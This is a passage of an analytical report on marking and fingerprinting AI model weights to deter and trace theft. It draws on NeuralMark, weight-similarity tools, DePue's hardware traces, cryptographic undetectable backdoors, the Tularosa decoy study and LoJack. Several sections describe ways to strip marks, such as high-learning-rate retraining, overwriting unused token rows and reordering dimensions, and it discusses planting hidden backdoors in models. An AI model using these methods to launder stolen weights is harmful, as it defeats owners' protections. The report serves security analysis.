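The proof that nobody can work out the encoder from a few examples assumes that the encoder is linear, meaning that it only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. The encoder in the main experiments is linear. Cryptographers avoid linear ciphers because someone who collects enough matching inputs and outputs can solve for the key. The guarantee therefore covers a thief who has seen only a handful of questions, and it weakens as each lawsuit reveals more of them. It also depends on the authority keeping the keys secret. If one body held the keys for many developers, a spy who broke into it could defeat all of their marks at once.

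### Hiding the place of a weight mark

For weight checks, NeuralMark comes closest to Kerckhoffs's standard. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, by Yao, Song and Jin, describes the scheme and assumes a thief who can find out which layers carry the mark and has the original training data, but has limited computing power.

The owner hashes a secret table of random numbers into a code of 256 zeros and ones. The code is the mark, and it also determines which weights carry the mark. The owner repeats the code along the list of weights in a layer and keeps only the weights that line up with a one, about half of them. After four rounds, about a sixteenth remain. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups, multiplies the averages by the secret table, and adjusts the weights during training until the results reproduce the code.

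In NeuralMark, a thief who invents a different key gets a different code, which selects a different set of weights. After four rounds of selection, the two sets should share only about one weight in sixteen, so a second mark written into the same layer mostly misses the first. The code also prevents forgery, because any change to a forged key scrambles it, changing both the message the forger has to match and the weights used to match it. The owner claims a model only if at least 88.29% of the 256 bits are right, and a forged key would reach that threshold with a probability below 1 in 2¹²⁸. In the tests, forgers succeeded completely against two of three older schemes, while forged NeuralMark keys got about half of the bits right, as guessing would.

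The proof covers only forgery, so the evidence on removal comes from experiments, mostly on small image classifiers. When the attacker wrote in a new mark with up to 1,000 times the normal emphasis, every bit of the owner's mark survived, while marks from older schemes were recovered at roughly the rate of chance. Larger training steps did more damage. The table shows the effect on an image classifier of increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

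| Learning rate | Accuracy of the model | Owner's bits still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.65% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% |
| 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% |
| 0.1 | 75.20% | 50.78% |

A learning rate of 0.1 removes the mark but also much of the model's usefulness, and the paper counts the attack as a failure. At 0.01, the owner's bits are less than four percentage points above the threshold, and the model has lost only about two points of accuracy. The paper did not test rates just above 0.01, where the mark may fall below the threshold with a loss of accuracy that a thief would accept.

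The attacker also trained for only 100 passes through the data, to represent a thief with limited computing power. Yao and colleagues justify this by saying that a thief with ample computing power would train a new model instead of stealing one. That is true at the extreme, but a thief could spend far more than 100 passes on a small classifier cost and still spend less than it takes to train a leading language model. The main attacks were on image classifiers, and the only language models in the study are two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

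### Comparing the weights directly

An owner who can compare a suspect's weights with their own may not need a planted mark. Training starts from random numbers and makes millions of small adjustments, so models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. If the two sets of weights are similar, one model almost certainly comes from the other.

A thief can try to hide a stolen model's resemblance to the original. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out in *AWM* which disguises leave a language model's behaviour intact. The thief can reorder the model's internal dimensions, rescale some weights, flip signs or apply certain rotations, provided they make matching changes elsewhere. The model's nonlinear steps rule out most other disguises. AWM first undoes the reordering and sign flips by matching up the columns of the two models' embedding tables,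 which hold a row of numbers for each token. It then compares two sets of weights in every layer, with a similarity measure that ignores scaling and rotation, and averages the scores.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of models in which one came from the other and 90 pairs of unrelated models. The related models had been through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, pruning, conversion to handle images or, in the heaviest case, further training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens. AWM separated the two groups perfectly, in less than 30 seconds per comparison on a single graphics card. An earlier method, REEF, scored 0.778 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With so few pairs, AWM's true error rates could still be as high as about 3% for false matches and 5% for misses, so a court would want a larger test.

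Cisco has released a free tool of the same kind, the Model Provenance Kit. It compares the models' published descriptions first, then examines the weights if the descriptions are inconclusive. A thief can rewrite a description, so only the second stage is useful against theft. That stage combines five measurements, including the geometry of the embedding tables and the values in small layers that fine-tuning barely changes. Cisco also supplies measurements for about 150 base models, so users can search for a suspect model's likely parent.

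Cisco's toolkit got four of 111 model pairs wrong in the company's own test. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives its precision as 98.1% and its recall as 94.6%, which implies three missed relations and one false match. Cisco says that all four errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width. That explains the misses better than the false match, and one false accusation among some 55 unrelated pairs is too many for a tool that might support a lawsuit. Cisco presents the kit as a way for companies to check what they have downloaded, and the test pairs are difficult cases from ordinary use, not copies altered to fool it.

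Comparing weights needs no secret. A thief who has read *AWM* and Cisco's code still has to make the stolen weights look unrelated to the original without ruining the model. The thief also has no reason to doubt that the evidence exists, because every trained model has weights to compare. An owner can announce that it will compare weights without having to prove anything or reveal a secret.

Using public tools to compare a suspect model with the original has three drawbacks that a planted mark avoids. The tools can't distinguish between copies of the same model, so the owner can't learn which server or customer a file came from. The comparison also shows that two models are related without showing which came first, although an owner who published a hash of the weights on release day could settle that. And a thief, who has the original file, can run the same comparison and keep changing the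 copy until the score drops, whereas a thief trying to remove a keyed mark gets no such feedback.

The owner also needs the suspect's file. Xiong and colleagues object that courts can't let accusers inspect other companies' weights freely, since a false accuser could steal a model that way. A neutral examiner with access to both files would meet most of the objection, but the owner would first have to persuade a court to order the inspection. Even modest evidence from a query check could be enough for that, so the owner could use secret questions to raise the suspicion and a public comparison to confirm it.

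### Marks that nobody can find

Cryptography offers stronger guarantees than experiments, but so far only for simpler models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a client and hides a backdoor in it, a behaviour that only a secret input sets off. A query mark is a backdoor planted by the model's owner, so a method that hides backdoors from clients could also hide marks from thieves.

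The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone can verify. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and gives a planted answer if it finds one. An owner could sign a new question for every check and never run out. Someone who can only send questions has no practical way to find an input that exposes the backdoor, because that would mean forging a signature. That guarantee doesn't cover a weight thief, who can look inside the model and may find and remove the part that checks signatures.

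The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights, the design and the training data. The contractor follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For marks, this would mean that a thief could not feasibly learn from a stolen file whether it carried one, or whether the owner was bluffing. The proof applies to a simple type of model in which random features are fixed at the start and training only decides how to combine them, which is not how large language models work.

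The proof also does not apply to the query marks that Nasery and colleagues defeated. Owners plant most of those marks by training a model on chosen questions and answers, much as an attacker plants a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors planted this way from cryptographic ones.

A thief may be able to remove a mark without knowing where it is, or whether there is one, by putting the model through a treatment that destroys marks in general. Goldwasser and three other researchers published a paper in 2025 on removing backdoors without detecting them.

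To guarantee that a mark can't be removed, an owner would have to show that any treatment that erases it also ruins the model. No such guarantee can hold against a thief with unlimited computing power, who could use the stolen model to generate training data and train a new one with unmarked weights. The guarantee therefore has to assume limits on the thief's resources, as NeuralMark and Nasery and colleagues' attacks do in different ways. For an owner, the useful comparison is between the cost of removing the mark and the cost of training a model from scratch. If removal costs nearly as much, the mark protects the model against anyone who steals to save money. If the light retraining that Brown and colleagues used to repair their compressed model is enough to erase the mark, a secret key adds very little protection. Nobody appears to have measured the cost of removing marks from the weights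 of large language models.

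## How a well-resourced thief would discount the claim

A thief who has the stolen file can measure how hard it is to remove marks from it. An intelligence service, or a rival company with its own AI researchers, has the staff to do this, so it has less need than an ordinary thief to guess how good the owner's mark is. It will rely on its own tests of the owner's claim where it can run them, and otherwise assume its chance of being identified is lower than the owner suggests.

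### What the thief can find out for itself

The service can plant practice marks in the stolen model, using published methods and its own keys, and then try to remove them. Because it holds those keys, it can check whether each practice mark is gone, which it can't do for the owner's mark. If it plants a mark by one published method in 20 separate trials and removes it every time, it can be 95% confident that such a mark survives less than 14% of the time, whatever rate the owner announces. It learns nothing from these trials about methods it didn't try.

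A thief who gets far enough into a developer's network to copy the weights may also copy its email and code, and may have a source on the staff. If the thief obtained the developer's key this way, they could read the mark, erase it and confirm that it was gone. A list of the websites the developer checks for the mark would show the thief where not to sell access.

A search that finds nothing also lowers the service's belief in the mark. Suppose that after the announcement it is 90% sure the mark exists. It then searches the developer's files, expecting an 80% chance of finding some trace of a marking programme if there is one, and finds none. Its belief falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10) = 0.64. In the running example, the expected loss drops from 108 to 77, below the gain of 100, so the announcement no longer deters the theft.

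Stolen documents can also make a claim more believable. An internal memo about a failed attempt to remove the mark is more convincing than a press release because its author wasn't writing for thieves. But the owner could plant such a memo, much as the United States allegedly fed the Soviets misleading data about stealth aircraft, and an experienced intelligence service would consider that possibility.

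The service also knows that owners benefit from exaggerating how well their marks work. It will doubt that the mark can survive attempts to remove it more than that it exists, because it has read how most published marks failed against researchers who knew the method.

### What an announcement can change

In the deterrence condition, m × s × x × c > G / L, an announcement mainly affects m, the thief's belief that the copy carries a mark. It can raise s, the believed chance that the mark survives, only as far as the thief trusts the owner's tests more than its own. It does not change x, the chance that the owner ever examines the copy, which the thief largely controls by choosing where to run the model. It also does not change c, the chance that a match leads to punishment, which depends on courts and governments.

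Owners can raise x by searching more, but they can search only models that somebody has made available. In the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, analysts considered whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had stolen an American model's weights. They could not determine this, but they thought it unlikely because they saw no secondary signs of theft. They expected that only the victim would notice such a theft. Even a victim who notices may not learn where the copy is running.

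### Choosing how to use the copy

The running example has mostly assumed that the thief uses the copy openly and unaltered. A capable thief could first alter the copy to destroy marks, which costs 10 and cuts the chance that a mark survives from 0.4 to 0.1. It could also keep the copy on its own machines, which reduces the gain from 100 to 60 but cuts the chance of examination from 0.3 to 0.03, or it could do both. The chance of punishment after a match (0.5) and the loss if punished (2,000) stay the same. The new figures are invented, like the original ones.

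| Use of the copy | Gain after costs | Chance the mark survives | Chance of examination | Net gain if m = 0.1 | Net gain if m = 0.5 | Net gain if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, unaltered | 100 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 88 | 40 | −20 |
| Open, altered | 90 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 87 | 75 | 60 |
| Private, unaltered | 60 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 59 | 54 | 48 |
| Private, altered | 50 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 50 | 49 | 47 |

A thief who has barely thought about marks (m = 0.1) does best by using the copy openly without altering it. Once the announcement makes the thief certain of a mark, that choice loses 20 on average, but altering the copy and using it openly still nets 60. The announcement lowers the thief's expected gain by 28 but doesn't prevent the theft. A thief who can't or won't alter the copy can still net 48 by using it privately.

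A thief does better by altering the copy once they put the chance of a mark above one in nine, so an announcement makes little difference to a thief who was already suspicious. Raising the belief from 0.5 to 1 reduces the thief's best result from 75 to 60. The 0.83 threshold for deterring theft applied to a thief who could only use the copy openly and unaltered. Even perfect proof that the mark exists wouldn't deter a thief who can alter the copy.

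How far the thief discounts the owner's survival claim matters much more. Suppose the owner says the mark survives deliberate removal 40% of the time. A thief who believed this would expect to lose 30 by altering the copy and using it openly. The thief in the table puts the figure at 10%. Open use breaks even at 30%, so discounting the owner's figure by just over a quarter is enough to make it worthwhile again.

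Whether displacement helps the owner depends on what the owner fears. A company worried about cheap competitors gains a lot if the thief keeps the model private, because the company loses no customers to the copy. If the owner fears that a foreign military will use the model to write malware, the announcement achieves almost nothing and makes it less likely that anyone will ever examine the copy.

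### When the claim prevents the theft

To prevent the theft, the owner has to make every row of the table unprofitable. That is easiest against a thief who can't profit in private. If private use is worth only 10 to a thief who wants to resell access, both private rows show a loss, which leaves altering the copy and selling access openly. An announcement prevents that too if the thief thinks the mark has more than a 30% chance of surviving removal. It also works if altering the copy costs more than 70 instead of 10, for example because the only reliable way to remove the mark ruins much of the model's ability.

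A thief who can use the model privately is harder to deter. Suppose the mark survives removal 35% of the time and the owner has a 16% chance of examining a private copy. The thief then expects to lose 15 by altering the copy and using it openly, 4 by keeping it private, and 6 by doing both. To deter this thief, the chance of examining a private copy would have to be more than five times as high as in the table, and announcing that models are marked won't raise it that much.

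An informant might expose the theft. A rival company that used a stolen model internally would have to let engineers work with it, and any of them could copy the file or tell the owner where it was. A mark could then confirm the informant's story. An intelligence service that lets a few cleared analysts use the model on an isolated network runs a smaller risk of being exposed this way.

Harsher punishment alone does little against such a thief. If the rest of the table stays the same, the thief's loss if punished has to rise from 2,000 to more than 33,000 before the thief gives up altering the copy and using it privately. Few owners could credibly threaten a foreign government with a loss about 17 times as large.

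### Marks that the thief has not found

The table assumes that the thief knows how well its cleaning works. By practicing on marks of its own, the thief can show that a treatment destroys marks made with the methods it has tried. But the owner may have used a different method, and the thief can't test for a mark whose form it doesn't know.

Suppose the thief thinks there is a 50% chance that the model carries a second mark of unknown design, and a 40% chance that such a mark would survive the cleaning. If the first mark has a 10% chance of surviving and the two survive independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. The expected loss from open use of an altered copy rises from 30 to 84, and the net gain falls from 60 to 6. If the thief puts the chance of a second mark at 60%, the net gain becomes a loss of about 5.

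The best argument for announcing a mark to an expert thief is that the owner only has to convince the thief that it may have missed something, not that any particular mark will survive. Developers have an incentive to keep their best methods unpublished, so a thief who has read all the research can't conclude that it knows every method.

The same suspicion of a second mark has little effect on private use, however. It raises the thief's estimate of the chance that an unaltered private copy still carries a readable mark from 0.4 to 0.52, but the owner hardly ever sees the copy. The thief's net gain falls only from 48 to 44, so the thief moves from open use to private use and still steals the model.

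Some identifying features arise without an owner planting them. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, found that models show repeatable biases in their predictions before any training, and that these biases depend on the seed, a value that determines the random numbers training starts from. They propose using the biases as lasting identifiers. They also argue that earlier fingerprinting studies may have given a false sense of safety, because those studies mostly tested whether one model descended from another after fine-tuning, when detection is much easier.

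*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes an untrained language model's strong preference for certain tokens to the design of current models. Before training, parts of the network push the internal representations of different texts closer together. The attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on the others, pulls the representations within each text closer still. They end up pointing in roughly one direction, which depends on the random seed and leads the model to favour certain tokens. According to the paper, this bias persists throughout training, so a thief who erased every planted mark might still hold a model with a recognisable origin.

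### Hardware traces in published weights

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, reported that the weights of six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contain patterns that point to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States requires a licence to export these chips to China. Nobody is known to have planted the patterns. The companies had published the weights themselves, and DePue was looking for evidence about hardware, not theft.

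A graphics chip creates a model's starting values by dividing the work among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on the chip's design. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first worker's numbers go in positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, and in positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. The arrangement therefore reveals the type of chip if some starting values survive training, as those for tokens that never appear in the training data often do.

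DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement, then tested the ones he recovered on weights he had kept out of the search. He estimated with a statistical model that the strongest accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The best results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

He also ran standard software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that 16 more rows were closely correlated and that training had partly changed the other eight. An H100, from Nvidia's previous generation, reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and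 changing the seed by one broke the match.

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026), its results matched the disclosures every time. Even with no errors in 24 models, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%.

The main technical objection is that another chip can produce the same pattern. DePue set up an AMD MI300X with only 148 or 152 of its 304 computing units active, and it reproduced the Blackwell arrangements. Nvidia and AMD chips do some arithmetic slightly differently, so he could rule out AMD for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 377 surviving values that differ between the two makers' chips, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't rule out AMD for the other five models, but he thinks AMD is unlikely because somebody would have had to configure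 a whole cluster in this unusual way.

Outside confirmation is still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but he didn't name them. It also cites a 14 November analysis, which found that the public code covered only five sets of weights, leaving out two of the six Chinese models, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

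DeepSeek released V3 in 2024, so its trace sat in a public file for nearly two years before DePue reported it. A thief who posts an altered copy of a stolen model also risks being identified later. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody finds a new way to identify such a copy, the chance within five years is 41%. The thief can then clean its own copy, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

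Altering a stolen model can also add evidence about the thief. According to Financial Express, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is built on weights that match the older Hopper chips, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. A thief who attached a new component to a stolen model might likewise leave a trace of its own hardware in that component. Many organisations use the same chips, so the trace would narrow the list of suspects but would not identify the thief.

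### What happens once a trace is public

Anyone who reads about DePue's method can work out how to defeat it. The clearest traces are in rows for tokens that never appeared in training, and a thief could overwrite those rows with fresh random numbers with almost no effect on performance. Other weights resemble their starting values more weakly. Reordering the model's internal dimensions should move these weights out of position without changing the model's behaviour, although an owner with the original file could probably undo the reordering.

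Developers can avoid leaving a trace in future by creating the starting values on different hardware, or mislead investigators by imitating another chip's arrangement, which the AMD test shows is possible. DePue recovered no trace from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but DeepSeek released that model before he published his report, so that result can't be a response to it.

The trace would also be weak evidence of theft. DePue found the same seed in DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, which are different models, and programmers often choose familiar seeds such as 42. Two companies that used the same seed, software, chips and layer sizes could start from identical values by coincidence. Comparing the trained weights gives much better evidence that one model came from another.

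DePue's work therefore supports a limited version of the argument from unknown marks. A careful thief may well miss a trace that nobody has published. But the owner has to know about the trace to identify a stolen copy, and once the owner explains it in public, thieves can remove it from every copy they still control. The method also works only on models with open weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes, so if a thief only sells answers through a website, investigators have no weights to examine.

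### Thieves who need deniability

So far, the loss from being identified has been 2,000 for every thief, but it depends on how much the thief needs to be able to deny the theft. A company that sells abroad, raises money from foreign investors or has assets within reach of American courts has a lot to lose. A government already under heavy sanctions, or one whose public expects it to spy, may lose very little.

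If being identified costs a thief only 100, openly using an unaltered copy nets 94 even when the thief is certain it is marked. Altering the copy isn't worthwhile, and the announcement makes almost no difference. If being identified costs 5,000, open use loses 200 on average with an unaltered copy and nets only 15 with an altered one. The thief does best by altering the copy and keeping it private, which nets 42.5. An announcement therefore changes the behaviour of thieves who need deniability much more than that of thieves who don't, but it may not stop either from stealing.

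A thief who needs deniability would also worry less about a match that only the owner can read, because it is easier to dismiss than evidence that outsiders can reproduce. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), American officials and press reports had alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell chips, but they hadn't published technical evidence. After DePue's report, anyone with the right chip and the public files could test the allegation.

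Even good evidence may leave the accused with an innocent explanation. DePue's report says the findings don't establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules. As far as Tom's Hardware could tell, Chinese companies may legally rent Blackwell chips abroad. The starting values may also come from different hardware than the rest of the training. DePue has strong evidence about which chips produced those values, but it is still uncertain whether that evidence would lead to punishment.

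A mark in stolen weights leaves a similar gap, because it identifies where the copy came from but not who took it. The company running the copy can say that it downloaded the file in good faith. An intelligence service that needs deniability can make this story plausible by posting the weights anonymously, so that companies in its own country can use the model openly. The owner may learn from the mark which server the file came from and when, but thousands of people will have the same file. Posting the weights gives up exclusive use of the model, but that matters less to a country trying to catch up than to one trying to stay ahead.

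## What hidden and announced safeguards have done to attackers' behaviour

No published study appears to have tested whether marks in model weights deter theft. Owners can count the thefts they discover, but not those that somebody considered and gave up. Thefts are also too rare for a field trial. If one developer in 20 lost its weights each year and announcing a mark halved that rate, a one-year trial would need about 900 developers that announce marks and 900 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer developers than that train leading models.

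Nobody seems to have published a laboratory experiment on whether marks deter theft of model weights. Researchers could run one by giving security professionals a copy of a model, letting them profit from it, fining them if the owner identifies it, and varying what they are told about marks. The closest evidence comes from experiments with decoy computers, studies of car theft and one leaked model.

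### The Tularosa study

Like marks, decoy computers can expose an intruder who doesn't recognise them, and a defender can install them secretly, announce them or only claim to have them.

The largest experiment with them is the Tularosa study, led by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a researcher at the US National Security Agency. The participants were professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021), which gives the full results, reports 139 participants, though the conference slides of Ferguson-Walter and colleagues give 138. The researchers analysed 123 of them after dropping two sessions with data or timing problems and one person who didn't qualify.

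Each tester worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. The researchers told testers to play a group of skilled spies who already had a foothold, and to gather information without endangering later operations. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real computers would, but every attempt to break into them failed. About half of all testers read a warning: "There may be deception on the network." The researchers randomly assigned each tester to one of the four combinations, so some read the warning when there were no decoys.

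| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins reported, per tester | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected EternalBlue attacks on real computers, per tester | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Testers seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files taken, in total | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

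EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the researchers had deliberately left several computers open to it.

Decoys hindered the testers whether or not they had read the warning. Every tester on a network with decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real computer. More than half of the commands that named a target named a decoy. In the Moonraker study, which Ferguson-Walter (2022) summarises in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, computers secretly gave intruders false responses to certain commands. Fewer participants completed their task than in a group without the deception.

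### Why real decoys with a warning worked best

Testers who faced decoys and had read the warning made the least progress on most measures. This surprised many specialists, who had assumed that deception works only when the attacker doesn't know about it.

Testers who were not warned tended to blame their failures on their tools or their own skill and try again. Screen recordings of this group contain 3,015 messages reporting a failed EternalBlue attack, compared with roughly 1,100 for each of the other groups.

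The warned testers went looking for the deception. They touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers, and aimed one common attack tool at about twice as many decoys. But they were less likely to try to log on to a decoy (11 did, compared with 22 unwarned testers). They also came to distrust real computers. One tester, the only person to identify any decoys correctly, also mistook several real machines for fakes and wrote that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." Just over half of the testers with neither decoys nor a warning tried to use a stolen administrator account, an obvious way to get further into the network, but only a quarter of those with both did.

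Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested many differences and left out most of the non-significant results for lack of space, so some of the reported effects may be due to chance. For the stolen account, they report a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the safeguards had no effect) of .0034, but their test statistic of 4.48 corresponds to about .034 for a comparison of two groups, which is much weaker evidence. The finding that decoys hinder attackers is better supported, because it appears in several independent kinds of data, including keystrokes and network traffic.

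The study's conditions were very different from those of weight theft. The testers had agreed to attack and were paid for it, so they chose only how to attack. A warning that slows an intruder may not deter someone who is still deciding whether to attack.

Decoys also interfere with an attack in progress, while a mark does nothing to a thief until the owner finds the copy. A thief who has been warned about marks therefore meets no failures to blame on them, and can search a stolen file for them without setting off an alarm. The Tularosa results apply more directly to fake weight files, which a developer could place on its network beside the real ones. An intruder who had heard about the fakes might spend longer checking which file was real, giving the defender more time to notice the intrusion.

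### Warnings about decoys that did not exist

The best available test of a bluff comes from the 28 testers who read the warning on a network without decoys. They reported 43% fewer successful break-ins than the 35 testers with no decoys and no warning, and fewer of them were seen taking valuable files. But they launched almost exactly as many detected EternalBlue attacks on real computers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the false warning on any measure.

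This is weak evidence that bluffing fails. With groups of 28 and 35, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.7 standard deviations, and the testers varied greatly in skill. The false warning might have had a moderate effect that the study missed.

It's also unclear how many testers believed the warning. *The Tularosa Study*, an earlier paper by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues on the design and first results, reports how strongly testers thought there had been deception, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Real decoys raised the average from 2.19 to 3.60, a clear effect. The warning raised it only from 2.58 to 3.21, which could easily be chance. The warned average includes people who had met real decoys, so those who read a false warning were probably less convinced than 3.21 suggests. The thief in the running example has to be 83% sure of a mark,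 and one vague sentence of warning doesn't seem to produce that much confidence.

Some of these testers did believe it. One complained of spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere", and another credited "successful deception" for a failure to break in. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy for a bluff to work well. A real company's network has forgotten machines and odd settings that a suspicious intruder can mistake for traps. A large model also has many unexplained oddities, and a thief who had heard about marks might mistake them for marks. But the thief could then alter every suspicious place, which might also destroy a real mark.

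A false warning had more effect in an earlier case study. Ferguson-Walter describes a team of three professional attackers that attacked the same working research network four times, about six months apart. On the first visit they knew nothing about the decoys, which made up 19% of the computers on their part of the network and drew 83% of their attacks. Before the second visit, the researchers told them that decoys had fooled them. The attackers still couldn't pick out the decoys, but they became more cautious and avoided the older Windows machines they had attacked before, including real ones.

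On the third visit, the researchers told the team there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled several real computers as decoys, and never realised that all the computers were real.

This bluff had an advantage over the Tularosa warning because real decoys on the same network had already fooled the team. A developer could similarly bluff more convincingly after publicly catching a thief with a real mark. But the case study followed only one team and had no comparison group. The attackers also learned from each visit, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of the false claim from that of their earlier experience.

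### Attackers who know how the safeguard works

Before the fourth visit, the researchers gave the attackers the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The attackers still found decoys harder to recognise than they expected, but they now knew what set off an alarm. They could avoid detection only by using slower, older methods and no longer sending any traffic of their own across the network.

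Ferguson-Walter counts the delay as a gain for the defender because it leaves more time to find the intruder. A thief who has already copied a model's weights is not under that pressure. If knowing the method means the mark takes six months to remove instead of one, the thief loses some of the model's value, but the owner may be no closer to finding the copy.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues warn that giving attackers too many details, such as the product's name and each decoy's configuration, would probably make decoys less effective. They say more study is needed on how much to tell attackers, and how and when to tell them. Automated attackers also seem to benefit from details. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites one that recognised 97% of a set of decoys when its instructions listed clues to look for, and 19% when they didn't.

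More recent work with human attackers has focused on the warning itself. In *It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You*, Reeves and Ashenden gave ten offensive-security professionals a map of a simulated network with 972 points, such as user accounts and computers. The participants first explained how they would get from a set of compromised accounts to full control. The researchers then falsely told them that some points were decoys that would alert the defenders, and asked them to plan again.

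Four of the ten couldn't offer a specific route after the warning. The other six chose routes averaging 7.7 points, up from 6.7, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = .109). No group planned twice without a warning, so the longer routes might have been people's second choices.

Some of the comments are closer to deterrence than anything in the Tularosa results. One participant said, "I might give up and find a softer target". The same person thought many attackers would carry on as if there were no decoys, because avoiding them is too much trouble. Reeves and Ashenden count 40% of their participants as having looked for softer targets, but these seem to be the four who couldn't name a route. Failing to plan an attack on the spot, in a session of less than an hour, is different from abandoning one.

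Reeves and Ashenden also suggest announcing deception where attackers already look. Their participants described searching LinkedIn before an attack for staff names and for job advertisements that reveal a company's security products. A developer could advertise for an engineer to maintain its weight marks. Thieves might believe this more readily than a press release, because the advertisement appears to be written for applicants. A developer without marks could also easily bluff this way, at least until thieves learned that developers were doing it.

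*Cyber expert feedback* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2023), a study based on questionnaires, found that experts were unlikely to expect deception. If they came across possible signs of it, some said they would do less and others said they would do more. Announcing marks might likewise deter some thieves and lead others to treat removing the mark as a challenge.

### Hidden trackers in cars

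Evidence about real criminals comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter that owners hide in their cars so police can find the car if it is stolen. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the system started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988, and covered 12 markets by the end of 1994.

Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has LoJack, a hidden tracker, so having it doesn't make a thief less likely to choose that car. Any deterrence comes from thieves knowing that some cars in the area have it. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used this in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* to measure how much the trackers protect everybody else.

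Car theft fell sharply after LoJack arrived, especially in large cities. The rate dropped by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other crimes didn't change much, so a general fall in crime probably doesn't explain the drop. The drops in individual cities may still partly reflect other local changes.

Only a small share of owners bought the device, so a thief who picked a car at random would probably have got one without it. Doubt about whether a safeguard is present still deters well if the safeguard nearly always works, and the tracker was more reliable than the mark in the running example. In that example, a thief must be 83% sure of a mark to stay away, because the mark has a 0.4 chance of surviving and the owner a 0.3 chance of examining the copy. If both chances were 0.9, a thief who was certain of the mark would expect to lose 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ×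 2,000 = 810 against a gain of 100, and a suspicion of about 12% would be enough to deter the theft. (These figures are invented, not estimates for LoJack.)

Car thieves lose the car when police find them, but the owner of stolen weights can't get the file back, and a mark doesn't broadcast the file's location. Car thieves also steal repeatedly and can learn from other thieves' arrests, whereas no leading developer is known to have caught a weight thief with a mark.

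Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional LoJack brought society a benefit worth 15 times its cost, but that its buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit. The rest went to other car owners, whose cars were safer because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one.

A developer that marks its weights without saying so would protect its competitors in the same way, if thieves knew that some developers used marks. Marking costs little, so this shared protection may not discourage developers from marking, but it does give each of them a reason to announce its own marks and leave the others exposed.

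### Trackers announced for particular models

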